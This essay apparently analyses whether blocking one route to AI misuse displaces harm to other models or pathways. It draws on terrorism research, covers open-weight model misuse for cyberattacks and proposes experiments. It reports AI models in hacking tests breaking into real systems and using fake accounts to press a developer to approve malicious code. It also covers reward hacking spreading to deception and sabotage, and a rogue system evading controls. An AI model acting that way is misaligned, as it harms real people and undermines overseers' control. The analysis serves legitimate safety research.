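The main alternative to a closed model is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. A closed model's developer can monitor and ban users, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

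Misusers who switch to open-weight models lose some capability. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026, for the research group Epoch AI) that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the gap at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap in general ability is smaller, at 93 days for the leading open-weight model according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

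Switching from closed to open-weight models doesn't make an attack more expensive. AISI had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got as far as Opus 4.5. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, it cost $1.19.

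The effect of restricting access to the best closed models therefore depends on what the attacker needs. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that open-weight models had made the dispute over access to Anthropic's strongest models largely irrelevant. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest American closed models. These views can both be right, because open-weight models can already carry out some serious attacks but not others. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in a controlled test GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. For attacks that only the strongest closed models can manage, the restriction delays misusers by several months. This is displacement by time, and it prevents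 harm if defenders use the delay to repair their systems.

In at least one case from developers' reports on banned accounts, a model's refusal apparently didn't stop an operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models. This doesn't establish that another model took over the planning, since an organisation of that size could have planned the campaign without AI.

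Groups that use several AI models may be using them for different tasks rather than switching between them. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes groups that planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the work. Models used this way are complements, so losing one could hold up the whole operation. Losing a model may also have little effect. OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian front organisation in Latin America, but Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that local employees, apparently unaware of the Russian connection, had produced much of the organisation's published research themselves.

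Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The offenders used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models except one case of distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers. Anthropic says safeguards make these two models much less useful for hacking, so the pattern is consistent with offenders moving to less guarded models. But they may also have preferred cheaper models, and the report covers only selected notable cases.

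The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models. An offender who switched to an open-weight model would disappear from Anthropic's records, just like one who gave up. Some displacement between models is very likely, but nobody has measured how much.

### Whether AI systems have lasting aims

AI systems can pursue a goal persistently, and sometimes harmfully, within a single task. In one test, AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake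 Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it also used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

A model assigned a hacking task can therefore turn to manipulating people as well. But the testers gave it the goal, and nothing in the incident shows that it would have kept that goal in its next task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In these cases too, the models look more like they pursued an assigned task too far than like they carried a plan from one task to another. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. However, the search began by looking for signs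 of internet access, so it could have missed a lasting aim that had not yet led to an incident of this kind.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. The idea that AI systems have aims that persist across tasks is therefore conjecture. Researchers have not ruled it out, but anyone arguing that a blocked AI would switch to another pathway cannot assume it.

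### Many pathways, but limited capabilities

The premise that AI systems have several pathways is better supported, because the same model can write code and hold a persuasive conversation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, pathway by pathway, the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that do not behave as their developers intend.

An AI agent may be able to start down a pathway without being able to finish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), AI agents at these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

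Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar view in METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

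Limited capability holds an AI system back on every pathway at once, much as a small budget limits a terrorist group, so the system gains nothing by switching. A metal detector, by contrast, makes only one attack mode harder. If METR is right, the low risk in July 2026 is not evidence that barriers on particular pathways were working.

Substitution could become a serious problem for future systems even if current ones are too weak for it to matter, because rising capability, like a rising budget, brings several pathways within reach together. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers another part of Anthropic's report, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant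 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Recognising a barrier and changing course

An AI system that cannot tell which pathways are blocked will waste effort on them, and each failure gives its operators a chance to notice. The evidence on whether systems can tell is indirect. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test. If they did recognise it, similar systems might also recognise a barrier. But no study discussed here measures whether a system can tell which of several real pathways is open, which is a different ability from recognising a test.

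Switching may be easier for general-purpose models than for terrorists. A group that knows how to hijack aircraft may need months to learn to make bombs, while one model may already have the skills for several kinds of attack. Anthropic reports that AI makes it easy for criminals to understand unfamiliar computer systems and adjust to them. But those criminals chose the targets themselves and moved between targets of the same kind of attack, which is a smaller change than switching from hacking to fraud.

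Switching could also carry a risk unrelated to skill. If a failed cyberattack leads the developer to shut the system down, the system loses all its other pathways too, just as a terrorist group can't use an arrested hijacker for other kinds of attack. The claim that a rogue AI system loses little by switching is therefore also conjecture.

### When training changes several behaviours at once

Developers can block a pathway from outside, much as metal detectors stop hijackers without changing their character, or they can train the model not to misbehave. Because training changes the model itself, training against one misbehaviour can make another more or less common, even if the system has no lasting aim and has not chosen to switch.

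Anthropic researchers described such a spread in a November 2025 study of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in other settings. Researchers call this spread from a narrow lesson to broad misconduct emergent misalignment. It makes the behaviours complements, since preventing the cheating should also reduce the rest. When the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable there, the models still cheated but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. The effect of cheating on other misconduct therefore depended on how training presented the cheating as well as on how much the models cheated.

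One training method can also push different misbehaviours in opposite directions. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) created 108 faulty models by training seven open-weight models to show one of four kinds of misbehaviour. They then applied seven versions of consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related questions. With the most effective versions, reward hacking fell in about 80 per cent of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75 per cent. Sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer, got worse in most runs and fell in only 12 to 42 per cent, depending on the version.

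Some versions of the method generate several answers and train the model on the one with the highest score. Suppose half of a model's answers are confident and half hesitant, and that 70 per cent of the confident ones are sycophantic, compared with 30 per cent of the hesitant ones. A single answer is then sycophantic half the time. If the method picks the most confident of three answers, its pick will be confident whenever at least one of the three is, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. The chance that the pick is sycophantic rises to 0.875 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.3, or 65 per cent. If the rates of sycophancy were reversed, it would fall to 35 per cent.

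In most of Africa and Mani's results, however, the score had little connection with misbehaviour. Much of the fall in reward hacking and emergent misalignment came from training the models on their own answers, even without picking the best. The study does show that a developer who applied one method to a model with both faults could get less reward hacking and more sycophancy. But because each model had only one deliberately created fault, it does not show that reducing reward hacking in a model makes that model more sycophantic.

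Other experiments have found several kinds of cross effects. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models on descriptions of unsafe AI behaviour marked with a special label. The models then behaved better outside the labelled context, even after later training on risky advice that the descriptions had not covered, which resembles diffusion of benefits. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a harmful spread, in which a model that learns to answer harmless questions it used to refuse may also start answering harmful ones, because it has learned to shift generally from refusing to complying. *The Missing Half* (2026) found that teaching models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce a separate group of risks that arise during training. The full title of *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) indicates that even the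 direction of the effect can depend on the design of the training environment.

Evaluators can also miss misbehaviour that remains in settings they do not test. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on bad security advice presented as teaching material. Such a model could look safe on standard questions, but up to 29.8 per cent of answers were misaligned when a question contained a cue linked to that training. The rate was zero when the model was trained on answers it had generated itself. An evaluator who used only standard questions could overstate the benefit of a correction, just as a database of transnational attacks would not record a group's shift to domestic ones.

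These experiments are good evidence that training against one misbehaviour can affect others. The way training generalises is enough to explain the results, so they are not evidence that AI systems switch pathways to preserve an aim.

### Defending one pathway or a shared need

Developers and governments can restrict something that every pathway requires, such as computing power or access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), instead of blocking pathways one by one. Which approach works better depends on how good the alternative pathways are.

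Suppose a rogue system has three pathways and makes three independent attempts, one on each. In one case, every attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. In another, the first pathway has a 25 per cent chance and the others only 1 per cent each. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds:

| Defence | Three equal pathways | One strong pathway, two weak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 26.5% |
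| Block the first pathway, no switching | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| Block the first pathway, the attempt moves to another | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| Halve the chance of success on every pathway | 14.3% | 13.4% |

If all pathways are equally dangerous, blocking one has no benefit when the system switches to another, and a defence that covers all of them does much better even if it is only half effective. If one pathway is far more dangerous than the rest, blocking it is best even if the system always switches. Developers therefore have good reason to block an unusually dangerous pathway first, whether or not they expect the system to switch.

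For closed models, securing the weights is the clearest defence shared across pathways. Someone who steals the weights can run the model for any purpose without the developer's monitoring. Anthropic lists weight security among the measures it uses to block harm. This defence is unavailable for open-weight models because their weights are already public.

Limits on computing power would affect both kinds of model, but unevenly. An attempt at a simulated network attack costs $1.19, so a single misuser needs very little computing. A rogue system would need far more to run thousands of copies of itself, so hardware restrictions would constrain it much more tightly. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. This concentration could make large users easier to supervise. But new capacity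 is doubling every nine months, so the same amount of computing will become easier to obtain unless controls tighten. A rogue system might also turn to fraud or theft to get computing power, in which case a shared defence would itself cause displacement.

### Where AI differs from terrorist groups

Some differences make substitution more likely for AI. A terrorist group has to train each new kidnapper, whereas every copy of a model has the same skills from the start. If one copy found a workable pathway and could share it with the others, they could all switch within hours. AI systems may also learn new methods much faster than people, which would remove the set-up time and effort that keep some terrorist groups from changing tactics.

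Other differences favour the defender. Every copy needs hardware that somebody has to power and maintain. Copies of one model also share their training, so a developer that finds a fault can correct it in every copy it controls, whereas no government can retrain every member of a terrorist group at once. But shared training also means a lasting harmful aim, if one arose, would probably be present in every copy. The defender benefits from shared training only if the developer finds the fault while it still controls the weights.

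### What data would show substitution

Evidence about people who misuse AI would have to resemble the evidence on hijacking, with counts of each kind of attack, weighted by harm, before and after a barrier with a known date. Anthropic has provided some of the raw material by sorting 13,873 observations of malicious activity by technique. Mishcon de Reya notes that use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent in these data and suggests that offenders had moved on to more serious uses. That might be substitution, but no particular barrier explains the timing, and offenders' skills and the models were improving anyway.

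Data from several developers would be much better, because one company's records cannot show whether an offender moved to another company's model. Researchers would also need reports from victims to catch attacks that used open-weight models. They could then compare attacks before and after a sudden restriction. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge* reports that American limits on access to top Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026 led to growing interest in open models, especially Chinese ones. This suggests that ordinary users look for alternatives when they lose access, but it does not show whether attacks moved too.

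Researchers can run an experiment on AI systems that was impossible with hijackers. They can give identical copies of a model the same task in a sealed simulation, block one pathway in a randomly chosen half of the runs, and count attempts to use the other pathways. Because the model is the same in both halves, any difference beyond chance must come from its response to the barrier, not from training. To measure the effect of training separately, they can train some copies against one misbehaviour and compare them with copies that did not get this training, leaving every pathway open.

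Such a study would need far more runs than AISI's test of Mythos 5, which found nine incidents in 43 runs, a rate of 21 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 11 to 35 per cent). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 21 to 30 per cent, researchers would need roughly 360 runs with the barrier and 360 without it. Even a clear result would apply only to aims that last for a single task. To test for longer-lasting aims, researchers would have to block a pathway in one task and see whether the model tried another pathway in a later, unrelated task.
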